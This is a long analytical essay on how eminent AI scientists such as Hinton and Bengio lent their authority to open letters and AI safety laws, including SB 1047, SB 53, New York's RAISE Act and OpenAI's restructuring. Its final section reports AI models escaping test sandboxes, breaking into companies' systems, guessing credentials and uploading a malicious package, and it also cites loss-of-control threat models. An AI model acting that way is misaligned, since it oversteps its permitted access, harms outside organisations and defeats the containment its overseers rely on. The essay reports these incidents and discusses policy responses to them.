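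The "godfather" label can also hide disagreement among experts. *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, by Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, opens with Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction, then gives the answers of five experts, three of whom said no.

### LeCun, Cho and Google's ethics researchers

Newspapers call Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun the godfathers of AI, but LeCun thinks the other two are wrong about extinction risk. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that AI "could actually save humanity from extinction". According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he thinks current systems have fundamental limits in modelling the world and in planning. All three won the Turing Award, so the award can't settle who is right, and a two-to-one split among three people doesn't show what the field as a whole thinks.

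While LeCun worked at Meta, he advised students not to work on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, although the company was spending billions on them. This advice also went against his own interest, which suggests that he meant what he said even though Meta paid him. Readers therefore have to judge the arguments themselves, which conflict less than the headlines suggest. LeCun's point about planning is mainly a reason to think that dangerous systems are some way off, while Hinton's analogy of a baby and its mother is about what happens once such systems exist. A person could accept both, but LeCun also believes that engineers will be able to design safe goals into future machines, and Hinton disagrees.

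Kyunghyun Cho of New York University objected to the "hero scientist" story, in which one great figure makes the discovery and then warns the world. Cho had worked under Bengio in Montreal, where they helped develop neural machine translation, and he told VentureBeat just after the extinction statement that he respected both Bengio and Hinton. But hundreds of people do the work in science, and Cho did not want the public to accept any one person's warning without question.

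Hinton's account of his career supports Cho on the history. He said in Stockholm that he would not have had the theory of Boltzmann machines without Sejnowski, who "could easily have been the third person named in the Nobel Prize". The organisers could point out that they published more than 350 names, but they chose to put Hinton's first and used it to recruit the others.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, made a more personal objection. She told Fast Company she was disappointed to see Hinton seeking redemption late in life, when he had not supported younger colleagues who took real risks to oppose Google. She meant Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's team on AI ethics. Gebru lost her job in December 2020 in a dispute over the *Stochastic Parrots* paper. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.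 Google dismissed Mitchell two months later. Hinton told CNN in 2023 that their concerns were different from his and less existentially serious. Hemmadi (2023) noted in *Hinton, Bengio, Altman sign letter warning of ‘risk of extinction’ from AI* that he soon faced criticism for playing down AI's discriminatory effects.

Judged only by what the speaker lost, Gebru's testimony was much better than Hinton's. She lost her job in mid-career over a paper about the kind of product her employer made, while he retired with his reputation intact. Whittaker was right that the attention did not go to the person who had lost the most.

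Gebru would have been the wrong person to front the extinction statement, because she did not believe it. She and Mitchell had warned about bias, environmental costs and the false impression that language models understand what they write, and their sacrifice is evidence that they were sincere about those harms. The criticism applies better to editors, who could have covered both kinds of warning, and to Hinton, who could have defended his colleagues in 2020.

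### Huang, Hinton and the bus

The dispute about Hinton's authority intensified in September 2026, when Ezra Klein asked Jensen Huang about Hinton's estimate on Klein's New York Times podcast. Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips train most advanced AI systems. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he replied, according to Scribner. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that he also called such talk irresponsible and brought up Hinton's old advice about radiologists. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, quotes a version in which Huang added, "All of his predictions have been wrong."

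PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang criticises the 'AI 'doomer narrative'* reported that Huang had complained in January about "very well respected people" who spread a "science fiction narrative". The organisers had recruited eminent scientists to counter the charge that extinction risk was science fiction, and Huang was now making that charge against the scientists themselves.

Hinton answered in the Guardian on 13 October that he was trying to get across how serious the danger was, not predicting anything specific. He argued that people would refuse to board a bus if they heard it had a one in ten chance of crashing.

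The example does not quite answer Huang's objection. A passenger who hears that a bus has a 10 per cent chance of crashing assumes that somebody has inspected the brakes, and Huang complained that nobody had done anything comparable for AI. Hinton largely agrees, and has called his own figure a wild guess. But Geo.tv's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) notes that Huang has insisted there is virtually no chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030. If nobody can calculate the risk of machines that have never existed, his prediction that it is close to zero has no calculation behind it either.

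The example also implies more than Hinton asks for. People refuse to board a dangerous bus because they can take the next one and waiting does little harm. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases thinks waiting would do great harm, and a patient on the way to hospital might accept a 10 per cent risk. Hinton has mostly asked for regulation and research on control, and he still says AI could bring people a wonderful future. The bus is a good reply to anyone who thinks a 10 per cent risk can be ignored because the disaster probably won't happen, but it cannot show whether people should stop building AI or only build it more carefully.

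In NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, Hinton says that Huang has "a large financial interest in not slowing down" AI because he wants to sell more chips. Huang may be sincere, but his reassurance did not go against that interest. He came closer to speaking against it when he told Klein that if laboratories, which are among his best customers, say they have no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

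### Hinton's forecasting record

Huang was wrong that all of Hinton's predictions had failed. For decades Hinton said that neural networks could learn to do complicated things, though by his account nearly everyone else in computer science thought this was nonsense. He was right, and Huang's company now makes most of its money from chips that train neural networks.

Hinton's radiology forecast failed. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"* reports that AI has spread to nearly every area of radiology, yet there is still a shortage of radiologists. Hinton has admitted that he put too much weight on image analysis, which is only part of diagnosing disease. The shortage would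 be worse if medical schools had taken his advice.

Hinton understood what the technique could learn to do but misjudged how hospitals would use it. The chance of extinction also depends on how institutions behave, such as how much control companies give AI systems and whether governments act in time. Inventing a training method doesn't give anyone special insight into that.

Hinton's other large error was thinking superintelligence was so distant that people could worry about it later. He told BBC radio in 2024 that he had not expected the field to have come so far by then. One forecast was too fast and the other too slow, so his record is a reason to treat his dates as very uncertain, but not to discount him as a habitual alarmist. In Stockholm he gave a 50 per cent chance of AI smarter than people arriving in between 4 and 19 years. The year before, he had guessed 5 to 20 years, so he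 had only taken one year off each end.

Hinton credits his success partly to stubbornness. "I'm very good at ignoring what other people say," he said in the same interview, though he admitted that most ideas held against everyone else's judgement turn out to be wrong. Stubbornness served him well on neural networks, but he moved his extinction estimate a long way towards his colleagues' views. That makes the figure less impressive as a personal insight and probably more sensible.

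He has since made a forecast that people can check quite soon. In an interview with the Guardian that other outlets reported in November 2026, he compared the summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face to the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. He also spoke of a "Chernobyl" this year or next, meaning something like a worldwide power cut or a hack that brings down the global payment system for a week. In 444.hu's Hungarian version he says that such an event may come, but in Știrile ProTV's Romanian version he says that we will see it. An uneventful 2027 would count against him if he said "will", but hardly at all if he said "may".

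## General warnings and specific demands, 2024 to 2025

In 2024 Hinton and Bengio went from warning that AI was dangerous to backing particular laws. Unlike the extinction statement, which proposed no remedies, a bill consists mostly of remedies, and scientists have less authority on those than on the dangers.

A scientist who supports an AI bill is in much the same position as an engineer who tells a town council that its bridge may collapse and that they should close it tomorrow. The councillors would be foolish to ignore her warning, but before closing the bridge they also need to know how much further ambulances would have to drive, what a ferry would cost and whether lorry drivers would obey a weight limit instead. She may know no more about these questions than they do, though she does know whether a steel brace would hold. Similarly, years of work on neural networks help in judging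 whether a company can test a model for dangerous abilities, but help very little in judging whether start-ups will leave California or how a court will interpret "reasonable care".

### A right to warn

The most modest demand came in June 2024 from current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) asked the companies to commit to four principles. A company would not enforce agreements that forbid staff to criticise it over risks, or punish critics by withholding money they had already earned. It would set up an anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent body, and would let staff raise concerns in public if they protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other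 channels had failed.

The last principle was the most demanding for the companies, and the employees softened it by agreeing that staff should use the anonymous process first, once it existed. They wanted these promises because ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the employees was legal.

Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell are listed below the signatories as endorsers. The separate heading was appropriate because the employees' case rested on their knowledge of matters that companies kept private, such as how well safeguards worked, and none of the three professors worked at such a company. But all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, so readers couldn't judge them by name. The endorsements at least showed readers that three well-known scientists thought the group worth backing.

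People could support this remedy without accepting the warning. The employees' list of risks began with inequality and misinformation and ended with human extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy can still believe that staff should be free to describe what they have seen.

The four principles did not become an industry standard. OpenAI had already conceded part of the first in May, before the employees published them, when it told former staff after press reports that it would not enforce its non-disparagement terms. Protection came later through California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026 and requires the largest AI developers to have whistleblower protections, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The employees deserve some of the credit, because supporters of California's earlier bill, SB 1047, cited their accounts of "reckless" development when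 arguing for such protections.

### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test them for dangerous capabilities, adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, and be able to shut down any model they directly controlled. Firms that rented out computing power for training would also have had duties, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the rules.

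On 7 August Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature, and gave the text to TIME. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation".

The four signatories said the risks were "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing, and that some might arrive within years. Three of them had spent their careers on AI and were well placed to judge this. The signatories also said the bill had no licensing regime, let companies assess their own risks, and did not make companies strictly liable, which would have meant paying for a catastrophe even if they had taken proper care. These legal claims were outside the three AI researchers' field, but Lessig, a law professor, could vouch for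 them.

The four professors also called it "false" that the bill would drive start-ups out of California. This is a forecast about business, and none of them was an economist by profession, so their signatures add almost nothing to their reasons, which readers can judge as well as the professors can. The reasons were decent, since few start-ups can afford a $100 million model, and a company would gain nothing by moving away if the law applied to everyone doing business in the state. But many start-ups build on models that large companies train and release for free. Opponents feared that the bill would lead those companies to release fewer models, and the professors did not address this.

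The four also replied to investors who had called the bill's scenarios science fiction. If so, they wrote, companies "should have no issue with being held accountable for mitigating them". This is a good argument for liability, because a company certain that its model can't cause a catastrophe loses little by agreeing to pay for one. It is a weaker argument for requiring testing and safety plans, which cost the same whether or not the danger is real.

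Employees of AI laboratories were better placed to judge that part of the remedy, since people who build and test the models know whether it is possible. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) published their statement of 9 September, which called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. The signatories included Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, and Rob Keele, the head of legal at Elon Musk's company xAI, who presumably understood the bill as a lawyer. The bill's sponsors counted more than 120 current and former employees among the signatories. Those at OpenAI were contradicting their employer, which opposed the bill.

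### Famous names on both sides

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University created ImageNet, the labelled image collection that Hinton and his students used in their 2012 breakthrough. In August 2024 she argued in Fortune that SB 1047 would harm small developers, academic research and freely released models. Bengio (2024) replied in the same magazine that he had "enormous respect" for her work but thought the bill a "light touch and measured first step".

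Andrew Ng opposed the bill, arguing that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. A coalition that called on Newsom to veto the bill made a similar argument. Its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), published by NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, says the bill's fundamental problem is that "it regulates model development instead of misuse".

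This is sensible for most harms. If someone uses a chatbot to commit fraud, the police should go after the fraudster. It is less convincing for the danger that most worried Hinton and Bengio, an AI system escaping control, because there would be no misuser to prosecute. It also works badly for a man-made epidemic, since punishing the culprit would not help those who had died. Ng's view of the remedy therefore depended on his view of the warning, which he had doubted for years. The same was true of Yann LeCun, who also opposed the bill, as did his employer, Meta.

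Some of Wiener and Newsom's fellow Democrats in Congress also objected. They wrote to Newsom on 15 August, just before a state Assembly committee amended the bill. Four days later, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the changes had added "flexibility and clarity" but said that "substantial problems with the underlying construct" remained.

The companies were also divided. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both signed the extinction statement, but their companies disagreed about the first serious American bill to act on its warning.

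| | For SB 1047 | Against SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| AI scientists | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell | Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun |
| AI companies and their owners | Anthropic (on balance), Elon Musk of xAI | OpenAI, Meta |
| Others | Lawrence Lessig, more than 120 staff of AI companies, trade unions | NetChoice and the groups that signed with it |
| Politicians | Large majorities in both houses of the legislature | Some Democrats in Congress, Governor Newsom |

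Someone who knew nothing about AI and wanted to follow the experts would get no help from the most eminent ones, because the 2018 Turing laureates had again split two to one, and Li's standing in the field is comparable with theirs.

The dispute also doesn't show that AI scientists were evenly divided. Even if 95 per cent of AI professors had favoured the bill, or opposed it, the other 5 per cent could still have supplied three famous names. Short lists of eminent people show that a position is respectable, and once both positions are respectable, another laureate changes very little. The longer list of employees is a bit more useful because they had direct knowledge of the testing, but nobody collected the names of employees who thought the bill was a mistake.

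One benefit of Li and Bengio disagreeing in the same magazine was that readers had to ask why. They differed largely over open models and the burden on small developers, which outsiders can investigate for themselves.

### Newsom's veto

The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, according to California Compute. The four professors wrote their letter more than two months later, so it can't have influenced that vote. The Assembly passed an amended version in late August by roughly three to one. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

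Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with the warning, writing that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that he disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored where a system was used and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one.

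The professors had cited the $100 million threshold to reassure start-ups, but Newsom treated it as the bill's main flaw. Wiener could hardly have satisfied both concerns, since a lower threshold would have caught the small firms that Li was worried about. Newsom was right that cost is only a rough guide to danger. But a law that covers only some dangerous models is still better than none unless it makes people careless about the rest, and he gave no evidence that it would. His complaint about basic functions applies better to the everyday risks of AI than to catastrophic ones. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if its owner sells it as a tool for writing emails.

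AI scientists do have relevant expertise on whether training cost predicts danger. But the four professors devoted most of their letter to innovation and to how light the bill was, and never defended the threshold as a measure of risk.

Newsom did not stick to his objection. A year later he signed SB 53, which also sets its thresholds by size. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts its heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* gives these figures and notes that New York uses the same thresholds. SB 53 requires less of companies than SB 1047 did. They mainly have to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, and these lighter requirements probably mattered more to Newsom than the threshold.

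The August letter therefore failed to get what it asked for. Newsom's acceptance of the danger is also hard to credit to the scientists, because his veto message pointed to an executive order on AI that he had issued in September 2023, nearly a year before they wrote to him. On the day of the veto he also announced that experts, including Li, would help the state write better rules, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. Because there were eminent scientists on both sides, Newsom could reject the advice of two Turing laureates and still say he was listening to the science. The campaign for SB 1047 probably made SB 53 more likely, but unions, actors and thousands of callers to the governor's office supported it alongside the professors, and nobody can separate their effects.

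Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Lessig and others later endorsed another Californian bill, SB 813, as the "most responsive, well-designed model yet". Unlike SB 1047, it would have let state-approved private bodies certify that developers met safety standards, and certified developers would have had some protection in court. The endorsers also included Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who had helped to develop the idea of private regulators. The legislature did not pass the bill in 2025. The four men's fears had not changed, but they now preferred a scheme that relied less on the threat of lawsuits. It is reasonable to support several remedies when none is certain to work. Still, a legislator who had voted for SB 1047 because Hinton backed it might have wondered which of the two bills he would choose.

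### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015, with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it created a company under the non-profit to raise money from investors. The non-profit's board controlled the company, and investors' profits were capped.

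In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The corporation would run the business, and OpenAI's non-profit would own shares in it and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. OpenAI said it needed far more capital and that investors wanted a simpler structure like those of its competitors.

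Musk was already suing OpenAI and Altman for abandoning the mission he had helped to fund. On 29 December Encode, a youth-led campaign group that had co-sponsored SB 1047, filed a friend-of-the-court brief supporting his request for a court order blocking the change. Hinton and Russell supplied statements for the press release (Encode, 2024). Hinton said that OpenAI had made safety promises and received tax benefits, and that letting it "tear all of that up when it becomes inconvenient" would send a very bad message.

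Hinton's statement requires no knowledge of AI, and a tax lawyer could have made it with more authority. Russell, by contrast, drew on his field. He said that the board would be giving up its ability to stop OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk, an objection that matters only if the risk is real.

The judge accepted Encode's brief but refused the order in March 2025. The following month, Fortune (2025) covered a brief from twelve former OpenAI employees. She declined to admit it, writing that she did not find it helpful to the ruling before her. Although the former employees knew OpenAI from inside, Encode had addressed the question she was deciding at the time. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (Los Angeles Times, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, 2026), so the lawsuit never settled whether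 OpenAI had broken its promise.

Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter published that April, had a better chance because its organisers addressed it to two officials with power over OpenAI. Attorneys general in the United States supervise charities. OpenAI was registered in Delaware and had its headquarters in California, so the attorneys general of those states, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, could go to court to protect its charitable purpose. The letter asked them to demand answers from OpenAI and to stop the restructuring unless the non-profit kept control.

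The signatories argued that no price could compensate the non-profit for losing control. They compared the plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to do other good works. They also quoted Altman at length. He had told Congress in May 2023 that non-profit control and capped profits kept OpenAI focused on its mission, and they asked what had changed.

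The signatories on this list suit their subject better than those in any of the other campaigns. After the organisers, the list names 11 scholars of law, business and economics, followed by Hinton, Margaret Mitchell and Russell. Two of the economists, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, have Nobel prizes. Hart won his for work on contracts, including who should control a firm when no contract can cover everything that may happen, which is close to the problem OpenAI's founders faced. Ten signatories had worked at OpenAI. Bengio did not sign.

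Mitchell had objected to the pause letter, and she and Hinton had disagreed about which AI dangers deserved attention. They could still sign the same text, because people worried about bias and people worried about extinction may both want a board that does not answer to investors.

On 5 May, less than three weeks later, OpenAI dropped the plan to end non-profit control. OpenAI (2025) said it made the decision "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general. Its for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, and the caps on profits would be removed.

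Jennings had begun her review on 9 October 2024, before the letter, so the letter may have been less decisive than its timing suggests. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Her press office had reason to credit her, but the attorneys general, unlike the professors, had the power to block the deal. Fortune (2025) listed regulators, safety advocates, competitors and Musk's lawsuit among the pressures on OpenAI.

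The "civic leaders" may not have been the Nobel laureates either. Other non-profits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned Bonta on 9 April. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent on 15 May, uses the phrase "civic leaders and organizations" when discussing that petition, which OpenAI said contained "serious misconceptions". The laureates' letter was probably one of several useful influences, and it gave two officials who were already worried a careful legal argument and the backing of respected signatories.

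A week after the announcement, the organisers wrote again to say that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction", but that OpenAI had to provide more detail (Not For Private Gain, 2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set the final terms in October. The non-profit can appoint the corporation's directors, who must consider only the mission when they decide about safety and security. A safety committee of the non-profit can halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the non-profit agrees to a change of control.

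Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the restructuring "a substantial improvement" on the December plan, though "still inherently contrary" to the charitable mission. The non-profit got 26 per cent of the shares, worth about $130 billion, compared with the stake of about $30 billion that the press had reported earlier. But it lost its rights to govern AGI and to collect profits above the cap. It can replace the corporation's directors, but all but one of the directors sat on both boards at first, so this power means little unless they are willing to replace themselves. Other critics were harsher and thought the deal "full of holes", according to the headline of CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

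The organisers had asked for OpenAI's old safeguards to stay, and by their own account they saved some of them. That was an improvement on OpenAI's proposal, but only part of what they had asked for.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Hinton and Bengio also backed, in June 2025. The version lawmakers passed covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train their most advanced models. It would have required them to publish safety plans, report safety incidents within 72 hours and pay for an independent audit every year, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

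Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the RAISE Act before signing it on 19 December. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that they replaced the spending threshold with $500 million in annual revenue, lowered the penalties and added an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. She wanted the same benchmark as California. President Trump had signed an executive order against a patchwork of state AI laws eight days before she signed, so it made sense to match an existing law. The changes also seem to have removed the annual audit, since The Paypers describes an external audit as an addition in Illinois's similar law.

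Not every change weakened the bill. Lawmakers had defined a "critical harm" as one that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of damage. The final text, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, covers incidents that could kill or injure more than 50. New York also kept its 72-hour deadline, while California allows 15 days.

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York has opened a registration portal, and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

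Hinton and Bengio had little influence on these details. The thresholds came from California, and the rest came from bargaining between the governor and the legislature, in which the companies' objections had some effect. The two scientists' influence is easier to see in Hochul's justification for having a law at all. In her signing announcement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, she wrote that "experts and practitioners in the field readily acknowledge the potential for serious risks". She could not have written that in 2009, when the AAAI's panel wanted to reassure the public.

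## Scientists, employees or anyone: who may join the list

Most of the general open letters of 2024 to 2026 aimed to influence governments or the whole industry rather than a particular bill. Their organisers first had to decide who could sign. Some chose experts, some brought together scientists from countries that compete over AI, some admitted only the staff of AI companies, and some let anyone sign online. The choice matters because people doubt these warnings for different reasons. Chinese signatures may sway a reader who thinks China will race ahead whatever America does, but not one who suspects that professors don't know what happens inside AI labs.

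### Economists on the next Industrial Revolution

The 2023 extinction statement launched with names its organisers had chosen. In July 2026 four economists released a similar list about AI's effects on the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names them as Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed their warning that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They asked for research on the effects and for policies and institutions to deal with them. The organisers counted 16 Nobel laureates among the signatories, while Reuters' *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* counted 15.

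Economists are the right people to ask how workers and firms will cope with a new technology. They have less authority on the premise that AI may become "radically more powerful" within a decade, but the list also includes people who build it, such as Jeff Dean of Google and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn* points out that the text is conditional throughout and contains no specific measures or dates. An economist who expects little from AI could therefore sign it, as did Daron Acemoglu, who is known for his low estimates of AI's effect on productivity.

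As with the extinction statement, the list doesn't show who refused to sign or was never invited. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, himself a Nobel laureate, has said that human-level AI would be like "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed". His claim is much bolder than the economists', but he did not sign.

### Scientists from rival countries

When Hinton criticised the pause letter in 2023, he said that the research would happen in China instead. A few Chinese professors could at least begin to answer that objection by signing, which a hundred more American professors could not have done.

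The International Dialogues on AI Safety are small private meetings of Western and Chinese scientists. Bengio and Stuart Russell convened them with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao won the Turing Award in 2000, and Zhang is a former president of Baidu. The participants met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024 and in Venice that September, and signed a statement each time. Bengio and Zhang signed all three statements and Hinton signed the last two, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the website of the non-profit FAR.AI.

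At Ditchley the scientists asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In Beijing they agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping to design weapons of mass destruction. In Venice they warned that loss of control or malicious use "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity" (Fortune, 2024). They wanted each country to have an authority that responds to AI incidents, and an international body to bring those authorities together. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* called the Venice statement the "first-ever consensus" between leading scientists of East and West on regulating AI as a global public good. "First-ever" is generous, since scientists from both sides had already signed statements at Ditchley and in Beijing. The Berggruen Institute, which owns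 Noema, hosted the Venice meeting.

The Chinese signatures show that fear of losing control of AI extends beyond California and Oxford. They are much weaker evidence of what the Chinese government will do. Professors in Beijing are unlikely to sign anything that would get them into serious trouble, so the statements may mark the limit of what the authorities tolerate, which would mean that the authorities tolerate quite a lot.

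Many of the same people wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which the journal Science published in May 2024. Bengio, Hinton and Yao are the first three of its 25 authors, who also include Russell, Zhang and David Krueger. They name human extinction among the possible results of unchecked progress. They repeat the Ditchley request for a third of research budgets, and want governments to be ready to license the most capable systems and to restrict how much those systems can do on their own. A co-author has to approve the whole text, so nobody on this list can have disagreed with almost every line, as Moshe Vardi did with the pause letter. The paper is therefore better evidence than any of the letters of what eminent scientists in both camps believe, though far fewer people will have read it.

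The Beijing idea returned in September 2025 as the Global Call for AI Red Lines. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) reports that more than 200 people and over 70 organisations backed it. The signatories included former presidents and ministers from Italy, Colombia, Taiwan and elsewhere, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. Three non-profit research groups organised the call: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a centre at Berkeley that Russell founded. They asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026, but left most of the limits for governments to decide. Jackson noted that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all signed earlier warnings but not this one, which called for binding rules.

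### The staff of the AI companies

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies released "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A day later it had 1,224 signatures, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who called "Pacing the Frontier" the most important open letter in years. The Future of Life Institute later put the number above 1,300, about a hundred times as many as had signed the "right to warn" letter two years before.

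Like the "right to warn" group, these employees know things that outside scientists can only guess at, such as how much of the research their employer has already automated. They also tend to own shares that gain from fast AI development, so calling for the means to slow it down goes somewhat against their interests. But OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within a day, and after that their employees risked little by signing. Still, nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some did not feel safe.

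The request was also milder than some headlines suggested. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described it as a plea to slow AI down, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don’t want a pause". They wanted the companies to have the option of slowing down, with outside support, if it became necessary.

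The companies employ far more than 1,300 people, and the organisers have not said how many they approached, so the list can't show what a typical employee thinks. It does show that concern isn't limited to a few disgruntled former staff.

### Anyone with an email address

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute opened its Statement on Superintelligence for anyone to sign. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable. Unlike the pause letter, it lists human extinction among its concerns.

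More than 1,000 people had signed when The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* appeared, and the Center for AI Safety soon reported 50,000. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Russell. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported that Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the actor Stephen Fry, and the American right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck had signed too. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed.

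Signatories interpreted even this short text differently. Russell told reporters that it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Whether he is right depends on what would count as a scientific consensus, which the drafters did not explain. If LeCun's dissent is enough to show that scientists now disagree about the danger, Hinton's dissent could later block a system that LeCun thinks is safe, and the prohibition might never end.

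The two conditions help justify the mixed list. A prince has no special knowledge of whether engineers can control a superintelligent machine, but he has as much right as a Turing laureate to say that he doesn't want one built without the public's agreement.

### The October 2026 letter on containment

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) was released on 13 October, after several months in which AI models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sandbox, a sealed environment for running software safely, and breached Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its Claude models had broken into real companies, because a testing partner's environment was accidentally connected to the internet. In one, the model uploaded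 a malicious package to a public software library, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) describes similar cases at Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems after guessing credentials.

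The scientists recommended that organisations developing, deploying or testing models capable of cyberattacks keep them disconnected from the internet by default, which engineers call airgapping. They also called for governments and experts to set up an international body to standardise safer ways of giving such models more access, and to record containment failures. Companies would have to report those failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

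Reporters made the proposal sound tougher than it was. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) uses the word "enforce", but the signatories asked for a body that sets standards and keeps records, with no stated power to punish anyone. Reuters also reports them as arguing that voluntary commitments were not enough. Their text doesn't say this, though it is a fair inference from their demand for compulsory reporting. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed, compared the proposal to the way the aviation industry learns from crash investigations. He said that countries could share reports without adopting a single set of rules, according to Arab48.

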